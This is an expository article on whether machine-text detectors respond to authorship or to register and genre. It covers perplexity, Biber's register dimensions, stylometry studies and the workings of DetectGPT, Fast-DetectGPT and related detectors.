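# Do machine-text detectors measure authorship, or register and genre?

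## Authorship, register, genre and predictability defined

A machine-text detector is a program that takes a passage and returns a score or label for whether a person or a language model wrote it. Universities run detectors on student essays, journals run them on submissions, and AI developers can run them on web pages before using the pages as training data. Many detectors rely on a single property of the passage, its predictability. Text from language models tends to be easier for another language model to predict than text from people, so these detectors treat a predictable passage as probably machine-written.

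Suppose a solicitor drafted a lease in 2015 and a chatbot explained a landlord's duties to a tenant this morning. Much of the lease consists of stock phrases from thousands of earlier leases, so a language model gives each next word a high probability. It also gives the words of the chatbot's answer a high probability. If the average probability is the same for both texts, a detector that uses only predictability must return the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them.

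There is some evidence that legal prose behaves this way. Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026), in *Glitter*, ran GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, over an administrative decision. Formulas such as "submit all required documentation within the prescribed time limits" were highly predictable, which they attribute to the amount of legal text in the model's training data. A test on real contracts is more encouraging for detectors. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, tried three detectors on contract provisions from US securities filings. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which both use a language model's word probabilities, reached 91.67% and 94.8% accuracy. Basani and Chen's own detector, a classifier trained on how predictability rises and falls within a text, reached 99.49%. They used three quarters of the data for fitting and the rest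 for testing, so these results come from tests on the same kind of text used for fitting.

### Register, genre and individual style

The lease is predictable because of the kind of text it is, and linguists divide "kind of text" into several concepts. *Register* is the way language varies with the purpose, audience and medium of a text. Registers differ in how often grammatical features occur. Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* illustrates this with friends talking on the way to a restaurant. They often say "I" and "you" and ask questions, because they are face to face and discussing their own lives. A news report has few of these features, because the reporter addresses nobody in particular and her own feelings are irrelevant. Both registers use nouns and pronouns but in different proportions, so an analyst has to count features over many texts.

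A *genre* is a conventional kind of text, such as a news report, a contract or a short story. Its markers are often structural features that occur once in a text, like the greeting that opens a letter. A lease has both a genre and a register. The named parties at the top and the signatures at the bottom mark its genre, while the "shall" repeated in clause after clause marks its register.

*Individual style*, which linguists also call idiolect, is the set of habits that separates one writer from others writing in the same situation. William Hague and Charles Moore both wrote conservative opinion columns for the *Daily Telegraph* in the late 2010s, but Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, could tell their columns apart by how often each used common function words such as "the" and "of". Grieve attributes this to slight differences in register, and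 he supports his explanation with multidimensional analysis, Biber's method of summarising many grammatical features as a few dimensions of register variation. If he is right, individual style consists largely of very small differences in register, and the two concepts are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

### Three questions inside the word "authorship"

"Who wrote this?" can mean which person wrote a text. Scholars ask this about disputed plays and courts ask it about anonymous messages, and analysts answer by comparing the text with known writing by the candidates. The question can also be about *origin*, meaning whether a person or a language model composed the words, which is what vendors offer detectors to determine. Or it can be about *provenance*, the full history of the text, including who or what drafted, edited and published it, and when.

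Questions about a text's author, origin and provenance can easily have different answers. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes one writer who drafts alone and has an AI system correct the grammar, another who accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and then rebuilds every paragraph. For Schnell's own paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and generated portions of early drafts; Schnell then rewrote most sections and took responsibility for the result. Schnell is the author, and he can state the provenance because he kept track of it, but the text's origin can't be described simply as human or machine.

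A detector analyzes only the finished text. Schnell separates the inferences people draw from its score. They first infer a machine source from a resemblance to machine text, then make a claim about what a particular student did, and finally claim that the student broke a rule. Each step needs evidence that the previous one does not supply. For example, a student may clearly be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help.

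### Surprisal and perplexity

A *language model* is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A *token* is a unit from the model's fixed vocabulary: a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. A chatbot writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The same probabilities can also score existing text. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, a help page for a well-known detector, gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI", where "assistant" is a likely next word and "detector" an unlikely one.

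*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$S(x_t) = -\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. *Perplexity* is the exponential of a text's average surprisal, which for bits means 2 raised to the power of the average. Suppose a clause in the lease begins "The tenant" and a model gives the next four tokens these (invented) probabilities:

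| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| shall | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| keep | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| the | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| garden | 0.125 | 3 bits |

The four surprisals add up to 7 bits, an average of 1.75, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a perplexity of *k* means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among *k* equally likely options. Replacing "garden" in the clause with the stock word "premises", at a probability of 0.5, would lower the average to 1.25 bits and the perplexity to about 2.4.

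Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) notes that the scale of surprisal varies between genres as well as between models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that the opening tokens of any story have high surprisal because the model has no earlier text to predict from. These tokens raise the average surprisal of a short text more than that of a long one.

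### Errors, rankings and confounders

A detector turns a score into a verdict using a *threshold*, the cut-off at which it starts calling texts machine-written. GPTZero, for instance, treats a text with a perplexity above 85 as more likely than not to be human-written, according to its help page. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human texts that a detector calls machine-written. The *miss rate* is the share of machine texts that it fails to flag. Moving the threshold to reduce one rate generally increases the other.

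Measuring either rate requires texts of known origin, which have become harder to find. *Gen-Review* (2025) ran the detector Binoculars on peer reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with a threshold of about 0.85 on the detector's own scale, meant to give a 1% false-positive rate. Binoculars flagged every review that the researchers had generated, a miss rate of zero. It also flagged some that human reviewers had submitted, but those reviewers may have used chatbots, so nobody can be sure which of these flags were errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) avoided this problem by using essays submitted before ChatGPT came out. GPTZero and a rival detector, Pangram, rarely labeled those essays "AI". When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "Mixed" labels and accepted its less confident verdicts, its false-positive rate rose roughly tenfold.

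*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A *confounder* is a property that goes together with origin in the data and also affects the score, so people mistake its effect for that of origin. Research on identifying human authors met this problem earlier. Wang (2026), in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, reports that a classifier's success at naming authors fell from 100% to 44.6% when the experimenters swapped the domains of the training and test texts. Wang asks whether such a classifier recognises the author or the conditions under which the author wrote. Register is the condition that may confound machine-text detectors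 in the same way.

### The argument and two objections

The worry can be put as an argument:

1. A detector's score follows the predictability of the text.
2. Human writing differs in predictability by register.
3. In test data and in use, register and origin go together.
4. So the score cannot be credited to origin.

The first claim is true almost by definition for *perplexity-based detectors*, which compute their scores from a language model's word probabilities, usually without training on labelled examples. Predictability does help distinguish model-written from human text. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), the median perplexity of model-written text was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human text, and perplexity-based detectors reached AUROCs of 0.891 to 0.931.

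Differences about as large as those that detectors exploit can also occur between kinds of human writing. *DataMan* (2025) reports one model's perplexity on different parts of RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text from early 2023, almost all of it written by people. Perplexity was 2.97 on code from GitHub, 5.26 on scientific papers from arXiv, 10.29 on Wikipedia and 13.05 on books. The figure for scientific papers is 0.40 times the figure for books, a ratio within the range that separated machine from human text in *Detecting the Machine*. The comparison is rough because the two works used different models and data, and the arXiv papers contain formulas and markup as well as prose.

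According to *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), which compared surprisal across 16 genres, academic articles and textbooks keep closely to a topic, while conversations and forum threads change subject often and become harder to predict. Professional rules can also make writing more predictable. In *The Perplexity Trap*, Banerjee (2026) argues that European patent law, by requiring clear and concise claims, leads human drafters to write in the same low-perplexity range as language models.

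The third claim is about how people gather texts and how they use chatbots. If a test set takes its human half from forum threads and its machine half from a chatbot's explanations, a detector can do well by distinguishing conversational text from expository text. A test in which people and models both write to the same tasks, in every register, would break the link between origin and register. Without such a test, nobody knows how much of a detector's success comes from origin, though origin may still contribute.

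Memorisation, like register, can give human-written text low perplexity. Pangram, whose detector competes with perplexity-based ones, says those detectors tend to flag the Declaration of Independence because its text appears thousands of times in language models' training data. That repetition would have the same effect whatever register Jefferson had chosen.

One objection to the argument is that language models may have a register of their own. Register would then be part of the trace that machine origin leaves, and it would be odd to call it a confounder. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) applies function-word counts and multidimensional analysis to ChatGPT's writing. It reports that one dimension usually separates the sources strongly, while the others reflect different kinds of variation. Evidence from *Voice Under Revision* (2026),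 in which three models rewrote people's personal narratives, also fits the idea. Average perplexity, measured with GPT-2, fell from 22.8 for the originals to 17.7 after rewriting by GPT-5.4, 20.7 by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The size of the drop varies considerably between models, which complicates the claim that there is one machine register. The objection also holds only if the pattern is more than *default model style*, the way a chat model writes unless a user tells it to write otherwise.

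The other objection concerns *trained detectors*, which are classifiers fitted to labelled human and machine texts. Their scores need not follow perplexity. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram is a trained neural classifier that does not use perplexity, whereas GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across a text. Pangram also reports repeated "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the detector wrongly flags and adding them to its training data. A developer can go further and pair each human text with a machine text on the same task in the same register. Register then does not predict the label, so the classifier has to separate the texts by something else. How well this works depends on how closely the texts are matched and whether the training data covered the registers in which people later use the detector.

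## How register variation is measured and how far it explains authorial style

To pair human and machine texts by register, a developer needs a way to measure register. Linguists have had one since 1988, when Douglas Biber published *Variation across Speech and Writing*. According to Grieve's summary of the book, Biber analysed 481 British English texts, about 960,000 words in all, from 6 spoken and 17 written registers, ranging from telephone conversations to official documents. He looked for grammatical features that tend to occur in the same texts.

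### Biber's method

Biber measured 67 features in every text, including past-tense verbs, contractions, nouns, passives and questions beginning with words like "who" or "what". Longer texts usually have higher counts, so he converted the counts into rates per 1,000 words. For example, 30 contractions in a text of 2,000 words give a rate of 15. A few features, such as average word length, need no conversion.

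He then applied *factor analysis*, a statistical technique that begins with the correlations between every pair of features across all the texts. For example, texts with many contractions may also have many second-person pronouns and few nouns. Factor analysis is used to find a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would account for these correlations. Each feature has a *loading* on each factor, a number that measures how closely the feature follows that factor. Features with large loadings of the same sign rise and fall together, while a feature with the opposite sign is rare where they are common. Analysts disregard small loadings. Lancaster University's *Multidimensional analysis instructions*, written for a tool that compares new texts with Biber's, set the cut-off at 0.35 in either direction.

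The procedure so far is mostly mechanical, but a researcher must then interpret each factor. Biber assumed that features which often occur together share a communicative function, a principle that opens *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (2012), the online edition of the book's chapter on interpretation. University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, a teaching page, lists the loadings on the strongest factor. Private verbs (verbs of thought and feeling, such as "think") load at 0.96, contractions at 0.90 and second-person pronouns at 0.86, while nouns load at −0.80, word length at −0.58 and prepositions at −0.54. The first group is common in conversation, and the second is common in the work of writers who have time to edit and want to pack in information. Biber therefore called this dimension "involved versus informational production".

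Weaker factors are harder to interpret. The seventh rests on a handful of hedging features, such as the verbs "seem" and "appear", and researchers usually leave it out. That leaves six dimensions:

| Dimension | Features with strong loadings | Registers at the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational | Private verbs, contractions and "you", against nouns, long words and prepositions | Telephone conversations; official documents |
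| 2. Narrative or non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns | Romance fiction; broadcasts |
| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", against adverbs of time and place | Official documents; broadcasts |
| 4. Overt persuasion | Infinitives, "will" and "would", verbs such as "urge" | Professional letters; broadcasts |
| 5. Abstract or non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "however" | Academic prose; telephone conversations |
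| 6. Elaboration in informational speech | "That" clauses, demonstratives | Prepared and spontaneous speeches, at the high end |

Registers that look alike on one dimension can be far apart on another. Professional letters and broadcasts both score a little below zero on Dimension 1, yet they are near opposite ends of Dimensions 3 and 4. A letter writer has to spell out what they are referring to, whereas a football commentator can talk about a throw-in "just below us here". Average perplexity reduces a text to a single number, so it can't preserve these distinctions.

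### Scoring one text on Dimension 1

To place a new text on a dimension, the analyst compares each of its rates with the corpus Biber used. University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* sets out the rule. Standardise each feature by subtracting the corpus mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then add up the features with positive loadings and subtract those with negative loadings:

$$z_i = \frac{f_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad D_1 = \sum_{i \in \text{positive}} z_i \; - \sum_{j \in \text{negative}} z_j$$

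Here *f* is the feature's rate in the new text, and *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation in the corpus. Suppose a tenant's 500-word email to her landlord about a broken boiler contains 15 private verbs (such as "think" and "know"), or 30 per 1,000 words. If the corpus mean is 18 and the standard deviation is 10, the email is 1.2 standard deviations above average on that feature. The table repeats the calculation for four more features. All the figures are invented for illustration.

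| Feature | Loading | Rate per 1,000 words | Corpus mean | Standard deviation | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs | positive | 30 | 18 | 10 | +1.2 |
| Contractions | positive | 24 | 14 | 20 | +0.5 |
| Second-person pronouns | positive | 34 | 10 | 15 | +1.6 |
| Nouns | negative | 144 | 180 | 36 | −1.0 |
| Prepositions | negative | 98 | 110 | 24 | −0.5 |

The positive features add up to 3.3 and the negative ones to −1.5, so the score is 3.3 − (−1.5) = 4.8. The email counts as involved partly because of the features it contains and partly because it has few nouns and prepositions. The lease it refers to would have a negative score because it has dense noun phrases and no contractions.

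A full score uses 28 features, adding 23 and subtracting 5. Standardising the features gives them equal weight, so possibility modals such as "might" count for as much as private verbs, despite a loading of only 0.50. Telephone and face-to-face conversations score above 30, and personal letters a little under 20. General fiction scores close to zero, academic prose and press reportage about −15, and official documents lower still.

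### Two columnists at one newspaper

These averages describe whole registers, but the same kind of counting can distinguish two writers. Grieve chose Hague and Moore because they were so similar. Both are upper-class British men of about the same age who studied humanities at Oxford or Cambridge, and both wrote the same kind of column for the same newspaper. He collected 130 columns by each man from 2016 to 2019, about 285,000 words in total, and analysed them in two ways.

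One was a standard exercise in *stylometry*, the statistical study of writing style. Grieve calculated the rates per 1,000 words of the 50 most common function words, then ran a principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that condenses many correlated measurements into a few scores. The calculation did not use the authors' names, but 94.6% of Hague's columns were on the positive side of the main component and 91.5% of Moore's were on the negative side.

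For the other analysis, he used 66 of Biber's features, dropping only the ratio that measures vocabulary variety, and derived new dimensions from the columns. The main dimension separated the two men slightly better, with 96.2% of Hague's columns on one side and 94.6% of Moore's on the other. The two analyses also ranked individual columns in nearly the same way, with a correlation of −0.90 between their scores, which was negative only because the scales ran in opposite directions.

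The features used in the register analysis are easy to interpret. Moore's columns had more past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns and verbs of speaking, all typical of storytelling. Hague's had more nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives), prepositional phrases and predictions with "will" or "would". One of Moore's columns recounts what a Frenchwoman told him at a dinner in Paris, while one of Hague's argues that migration threatens the unity of the EU more than the eurozone does. Grieve concludes that Moore tends to narrate and Hague to expound. The function words fit this interpretation too, since "was", "he" and "his" were associated with Moore and "to", "will" and "with" with Hague.

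Grieve argues that the usual explanation, that each author has a personal dialect, can't account for these results. Sociolinguists study choices between forms with the same meaning, such as "boot" and "trunk", and measure how often a speaker picks one when either would do. "The" and "of" have no such alternatives, so a theory of dialect can't explain why one writer uses "of" more often than another. Research on register explains such frequencies by what people are trying to do with a text.

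One exception in Grieve's data is the use of "which" as a relative pronoun. Moore used it 66 times and Hague 9 times, and Grieve accepts that the difference may be due to dialect. "That" would often have worked equally well, so the choice looks like a small personal habit of the kind forensic linguists look for in an anonymous message.

Grieve's percentages describe how well a dimension separates the columns from which he derived it. They are not accuracy rates, because he didn't go on to attribute unseen columns. His two register dimensions explained 9.2% and 6.5% of the variance, leaving most of the variation among the columns unexplained. The analyses also agree partly because they count some of the same words under different names. "Was", for example, is a past-tense verb, and "he" is a third-person pronoun. Grieve shows convincingly that, for these two men, a difference in function words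 has an intelligible cause. But he studied only two authors, in one newspaper and one genre, so he can't show that the same cause operates generally, and he presents the general claim as a hypothesis.

Explaining the difference between Hague and Moore by register also raises a conceptual difficulty, because register is variation according to situation and they were writing in the same situation. Grieve answers that they had slightly different things to say and chose different ways to say them, so each used a subtly different register. Gracheva (2023), in a dissertation on variation within registers, gives this some support by pointing out that a register varies considerably between texts and even within a single text. But if every difference in rhetorical strategy counts as a difference in register, then any two writers who differ will by definition be writing in different registers, so the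 claim needs a test that it could fail.

### Two hundred people, four letters each

Such a test requires the same people to write in several situations. In *Register versus idiolect variation*, Cvrček, Komrsková and colleagues (2018) analysed letters by 200 native speakers of Czech, balanced by age, gender and education. Each wrote four letters of 180 to 200 words on a single day. Two were informal (a letter from a holiday and an apology) and two were formal (a complaint and a cover letter for a job). Because everyone wrote all four, the researchers could estimate the influence of the task separately from that of the writer.

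They scored the letters on eight dimensions they had already derived, by Biber's method, from a varied corpus of Czech. They then used three statistical methods to divide the explained variation between task and writer. Analysis of variance attributed 61% to the task and 39% to the writer, a rank-based test 63% and 37%, and a mixed-effects model 73% and 27%. A simpler comparison, of distances between letters in the eight-dimensional space, showed the same pattern. Two letters by one person were on average 1.46 units apart, while two letters on one task by different people were 1.10 apart. After adding a method of its own, the team estimated that register explains 1.5 times as much variation as the individual.

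The shares in each pair add up to 100%, so they show how task and writer divide the variation they jointly explain, and leave out the rest. The experiment probably understates the effect of register in one way, because all four texts were letters, which differ less from each other than from a contract or a novel. In other ways it limits the measured effect of the writer. Two hundred words give personal habits little room to show. More importantly, the researchers measured the letters on dimensions designed to capture differences between kinds of text. A habit like Moore's "which" would hardly affect a score on those dimensions, however consistently a person used it.

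Writers also differed from one another most in the holiday letters, and the two formal tasks overlapped heavily. Cvrček and colleagues infer that more rigid and conventional types of text leave less room for individual variation. A solicitor's lease is at the rigid end, so it contains fewer traces of its writer, human or machine, than a holiday letter does.

### The case for habits that persist

Supporters of the idiolect account accept that register matters, but hold that people also carry habits from one situation to another. The forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard made the strong claim that every native speaker has "their own distinct and individual version of the language". Wang collects the evidence on both sides.

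The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues, in which 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. A classifier trained on five topics and tested on the sixth identified the right student 94% of the time. When trained on five genres and tested on the sixth, it was right 82% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Changing the genre therefore reduced accuracy more than changing the topic, as the register account predicts, but the classifier still usually identified the student. The 82% figure may overstate the role of personal style a little, because each student wrote about the same six topics in every genre, so the classifier could have picked up a student's opinions as well as their grammar.

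Other results support this under narrower conditions. Barlow found that six White House press secretaries, who did the same job in the same register, could be told apart by preferences that lasted at least a year or two. Barlow and Nini asked 18 people to summarise one source text twice, thirty days apart. Every writer produced at least one string of seven to nine characters that appeared in both of their summaries and in nobody else's. Because the task and content were fixed, differences in situation are unlikely to explain these strings. The experiment doesn't show whether the writers would keep these habits in other kinds of text.

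Some equally strong evidence suggests that register can obscure authorial style. When Baayen and colleagues analysed common words, the two strongest patterns mainly reflected register, and differences between authors appeared only in the third. One writer's crime fiction resembled other people's crime fiction more than it resembled his own literary criticism. In research on nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese, classifiers identified authors well within either variety but performed near chance when trained on the classical texts and tested on the vernacular ones. Mollin searched three million words for phrases peculiar to Tony Blair and had to screen out most of the candidates because they belonged to the register of political speech.

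A classifier that fails when the register changes may also have missed authorial habits that were present in the text. In the test mentioned earlier, where accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, every author wrote in one domain during training and another at test time, so the classifier could succeed in training by recognising the domain. Bischoff and colleagues also ran a milder version, in which they included a few examples of each author in the other domain and replaced less frequent words with placeholders. Accuracy then fell by less than four percentage points. The authors' habits were in the original training data too, but the classifier could tell the authors apart without using them.

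Wang doesn't choose between the accounts. Register was the larger influence in the Czech experiment, but Goldstein-Stewart's students remained recognisable when the genre changed, so a strong version of either account is hard to sustain. The remaining disagreement is about Grieve's explanation, and whether the difference between Moore and Hague comes from what they were trying to do in those columns or would also appear in their other writing.

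To find out, a researcher could collect speeches, letters and books by both men and compare them register by register. If Moore were the more narrative writer in every register, the preference would look like a personal habit that also shows up on a register dimension. If the gap shrank or reversed depending on the task, that would support Grieve's explanation. The researcher would have to specify beforehand which differences count as personal and which as situational under each account. Otherwise, a supporter of either account could claim any result as evidence for it.

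Wang identifies three existing designs that could do this on a larger scale. The HIATUS programme, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, recruited people who each wrote in five genres, from board-game reviews to posts on science forums. Wegmann and colleagues compared different authors within the same online conversation, so that topic could no longer distinguish them. One of their models had an AUROC of 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere on Reddit and 0.58 when they came from one conversation. Liu and colleagues used parallel translations, which hold content constant. Wang proposes testing a single method on all three. A comparable crossed design for detectors would replace author with origin.

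### Formality mistaken for age

Readers of an anonymous text can mistake features of the situation it was written in for features of its author. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested whether language models make the same mistake. Three community college students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old wrote formally, calling happiness a concept with numerous interpretations, while the 45-year-old joked about season tickets for ice hockey. Lee gave the answers to six models, five of them among the strongest available in mid-2026, and asked each model to match the answers to three labels giving the writers' age and gender.

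Random matching would be right a third of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 94%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5 scored 35%, the older GPT-4o 25% and DeepSeek V4 23%, though these three reported average confidence of between 73% and 88%. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults in 90% of trials, and the other two did so in 81%. The models' stated reasons included the writer's emotional maturity. A teenager writing for a teacher has good reason to be formal, so the models treated formality that reflected the exam as evidence about the writer.

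When Lee removed the labels and asked directly for an age, every model missed 17 by more than three years in at least two-thirds of its attempts. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 missed by that much every time.

Lee chose texts that run against the stereotype and used only three, all on one topic, so the percentages aren't general error rates. Lee also didn't give the task to human judges, who might well have made the same mistake. The experiment is more informative about what changes a model's answer. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the texts came from "a community-college biology final" cut its accuracy from 94% to 69%. Adding a sentence reminding the models that writers may adapt their register to their audience raised accuracy from 63% to 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol and to 100% for Claude Fable 5, but made no detectable difference for the three weakest models.

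## How perplexity-based detectors turn predictability into a verdict

The simplest perplexity-based detectors score a passage by its average surprisal. Most newer ones compare that average with an estimate of how surprising the passage should be, so their scores only partly follow the predictability of the text.

### Why model-written text is predictable

Developers train a language model to predict a huge collection of mostly human text as well as possible, by minimising the logarithm of perplexity. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, therefore think it reasonable that a model's own output should be predictable to it. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, add that a model learns how writers behave collectively, whereas one person chooses words to suit a meaning and a context.

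The predictability of a chatbot's text depends on how its words are chosen as well as on its training. If a chatbot drew words strictly according to its probabilities, a word with a probability of one in eight would turn up an eighth of the time, and the text would be, on average, exactly as surprising as the probabilities imply. In practice, developers usually push the choice further towards probable words. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the k most probable next tokens, and *nucleus sampling* keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a limit such as 0.96.

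Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, measured how sampling affects a detector that uses only average log-probability. On news articles by five models, the detector's AUROC was 0.83 when the models sampled from all their tokens, 0.87 with top-k sampling and 0.92 with nucleus sampling. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, may also make text easier to detect. Bao and colleagues suggest it as one reason their detector had a higher AUROC on text from ChatGPT (0.96) than on text from the older GPT-3 (0.87).

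### The missing prompt

A chatbot generates words that are probable given its prompt, but the detector usually doesn't have the prompt. Hans and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4's answer to a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The word "capybara" is easy to predict from the request, but a detector that has only the answer will give it a low probability. Falcon, the open model the researchers used for scoring, gave the answer a perplexity score of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector relying on perplexity alone would classify it as human.

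A detector can also mistake a person's writing for a machine's. A person or a program that continues "1, 2, 3," with "4, 5, 6" produces text with almost no surprisal. Some contexts produce high perplexity and others low, regardless of who is writing, which Hans and colleagues call the "capybara problem."

A prompt determines a text's register, among other things. A lease and a ghost story will differ greatly in average surprisal, whether a model or a person writes them. Schnell argues that even one model's output depends on its prompt, system instructions and sampling settings, so there is no single distribution of machine writing to compare a passage against. He concludes that predictability can be a real signal and still have more than one possible cause.

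### A threshold on average surprisal

The oldest method averages the surprisals and compares the result with a threshold. For a passage of *L* tokens, the average is the log-perplexity:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *x* with the subscript "<t" stands for all the tokens before position *t*. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) still includes a detector of this kind as a baseline, using probabilities from Meta's open model LLaMA-3-8B. Dividing by *L* adjusts for the length of the passage, but the formula doesn't adjust for its register.

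La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, used GPT-Neo, a small open model, to measure the perplexity of texts from RAID, a detection benchmark with human and machine writing in eight domains. In every domain, human texts averaged at least twice the perplexity of machine texts, so low perplexity is good evidence of machine origin within a domain. Across domains, the ranges overlap. Human recipes and machine-written poems both averaged 7.3, so a threshold low enough to classify the average human recipe as human would also classify the average machine-written poem as human.

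### Variation in surprisal across a text

GPTZero's other signal is "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across a text. The assumption is that people mix routine phrasing with odd choices, so perplexity varies more in their writing than in a model's. GPTZero probably no longer works this way, since *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes the current product as a neural classifier trained on human and machine text.

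Basani and Chen's detector, DivEye, is a more exact version of the idea. GPT-2 supplies the surprisal *S* of each token. DivEye then calculates how far surprisal moves from one token to the next, and how far those movements themselves change:

$$\Delta S_t = S_t - S_{t-1}, \qquad \Delta^2 S_t = \Delta S_t - \Delta S_{t-1}$$

Suppose one four-token passage has surprisals of 1, 4, 0.5 and 2.5 bits, and another has 2, 2.5, 1.5 and 2. Both average 2 bits, so a perplexity threshold can't separate them, but the variance is 2.5 for the first and about 0.17 for the second. Surprisal also changes more from token to token in the first passage (3, −3.5 and 2 bits) than in the second (0.5, −1 and 0.5).

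DivEye summarises a text in nine numbers. Four are the mean, variance, skewness (whether a few values are unusually high) and kurtosis (how common extreme values are) of the surprisals. Two more are the mean and variance of the movements. The last three are the variance, irregularity and tendency to cluster of the changes in the movements. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program that combines many decision trees, learns from labelled examples how to turn the nine numbers into a verdict. In Basani and Chen's analysis, the last three numbers contributed most to the result, at 39.4%.

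Variance and differences in surprisal do not depend on the overall level of predictability. If a lease differed from a diary only in that every token was one bit less surprising, these measures would be the same for both. But registers also differ in how evenly surprisal is spread. A lease alternates between stock phrases and names, dates and sums of money that no model could guess. DivEye also includes the mean among its nine numbers, and it is partly a trained detector because it uses labelled examples, so any link between register and origin in those examples can affect its verdicts.

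### DetectGPT and its reworded copies

Mitchell and colleagues took a different approach and compared each passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Their hypothesis was that a model's own text lies near a local peak of probability, so that almost any small rewording makes it less probable. Human text has no such tendency, and rewording may raise or lower its probability. DetectGPT tests this in four steps:

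1. Hide randomly chosen two-word spans until about 15% of the passage is missing.
2. Have T5, a model built to fill gaps, write replacements. Repeat to obtain about 100 altered copies.
3. Score the original and every copy with the language model suspected of writing the passage.
4. Subtract the copies' average log-probability from the original's, divide by the standard deviation of the copies' scores, and call the passage machine-written if the result exceeds a threshold.

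Before the division by the standard deviation, the score is

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

where *x̃* is an altered copy and 𝔼 denotes the average over copies. Mitchell and colleagues show that this difference approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the passage, or how steeply it falls away in every direction.

Each altered copy that DetectGPT makes keeps the length of the original and most of its topic and register, so subtracting one text's surprisal from the other's removes much of the effect of those features. In the DetectGPT paper, a threshold slightly below 0.1 separated human from machine text in all four domains plotted, which matters when a user doesn't know the domain in advance. In 2023, DetectGPT's AUROC on news articles by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier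 method of the same type.

The subtraction doesn't fully solve the capybara problem. DetectGPT gave the astrophysicist passage 0.14, below the threshold of 0.17 that Hans and colleagues used, so it classified the passage as human. Fixed phrases are another difficulty. If T5 replaces part of "jointly and severally liable", nearly every alternative will be much less probable, so a solicitor's clause may score like a model's paragraph.

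DetectGPT works best when the model that scores the text is also the one that wrote it, which researchers call the *white-box* setting. In the *black-box* setting, a different model has to do the scoring. When Bao and colleagues retested DetectGPT on text from five open models, its average AUROC was 0.96 in the white-box setting and 0.87 in the black-box setting.

### Fast-DetectGPT and the surprisal to expect

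Scoring 100 altered copies of every passage is slow, so Bao and colleagues designed Fast-DetectGPT to use only the original passage. At each position, it considers the words that could have followed the preceding words. One model, *q*, supplies the probabilities of these alternatives, and another, *p*, scores both the alternatives and the real word. The same model can do both.

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}, \qquad \tilde{\mu} = \sum_{t}\sum_{v} q(v \mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

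The inner sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, so *μ̃* is the average log-probability the passage would have if each word had been sampled from *q*. The denominator *σ̃* is the standard deviation around that average. A score well above zero means the real words were more probable than the alternatives, and the detector classifies the passage as machine-written. Bao and colleagues first estimated *μ̃* by drawing 10,000 alternatives, then found they could calculate it exactly. Fast-DetectGPT processed text from five models in 233 seconds, compared with 79,113 seconds (about 22 hours) for DetectGPT.

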